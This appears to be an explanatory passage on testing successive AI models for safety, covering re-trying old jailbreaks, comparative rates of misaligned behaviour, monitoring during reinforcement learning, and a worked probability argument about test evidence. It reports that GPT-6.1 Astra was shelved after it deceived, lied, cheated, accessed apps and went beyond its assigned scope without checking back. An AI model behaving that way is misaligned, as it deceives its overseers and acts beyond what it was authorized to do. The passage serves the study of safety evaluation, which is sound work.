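| Attempts to repeat jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) from earlier testing | The model tested | Old attacks are still worth trying |

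In the simulation, Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior about half as often as Sol. This is evidence of improvement, but whether Astra's rate is acceptable depends on how low it is in absolute terms. OpenAI carried over the old attacks and the comparison with Sol from earlier models, but still had to run the tests on Astra.

It is easier to justify extending precautions from one model to another than to justify assuming that both are safe. OpenAI requires its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. Monitoring a model that turns out to be harmless wastes some computing power, but relying on Sol's good behavior could do much more harm if the new model behaves differently.

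OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows why this matters. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, after planning to launch the model in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

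Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Anyone who assumed the same of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been wrong about one of the properties that kept it from release. OpenAI found the problem because it tested the new model. The case shows that a developer can't assume that a good result for one model holds for its successor, even when the two are closely related. It doesn't show how much the random seed alone can change the outcome, since the two models presumably also differed in their training.

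A model's failure is also evidence about the next model trained with the same recipe. Suppose a company's tests pass 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If half of the recipe's models are bad, a model that passes still has about a 10% chance of being bad. If earlier failures suggest that 90% are bad, that chance rises to about 49%. The company should therefore require stronger evidence after a failure unless it has found and fixed the cause. If it tries to fix the problem by training on the tests, more bad models may pass, which would make a good score even weaker evidence that a model is good.
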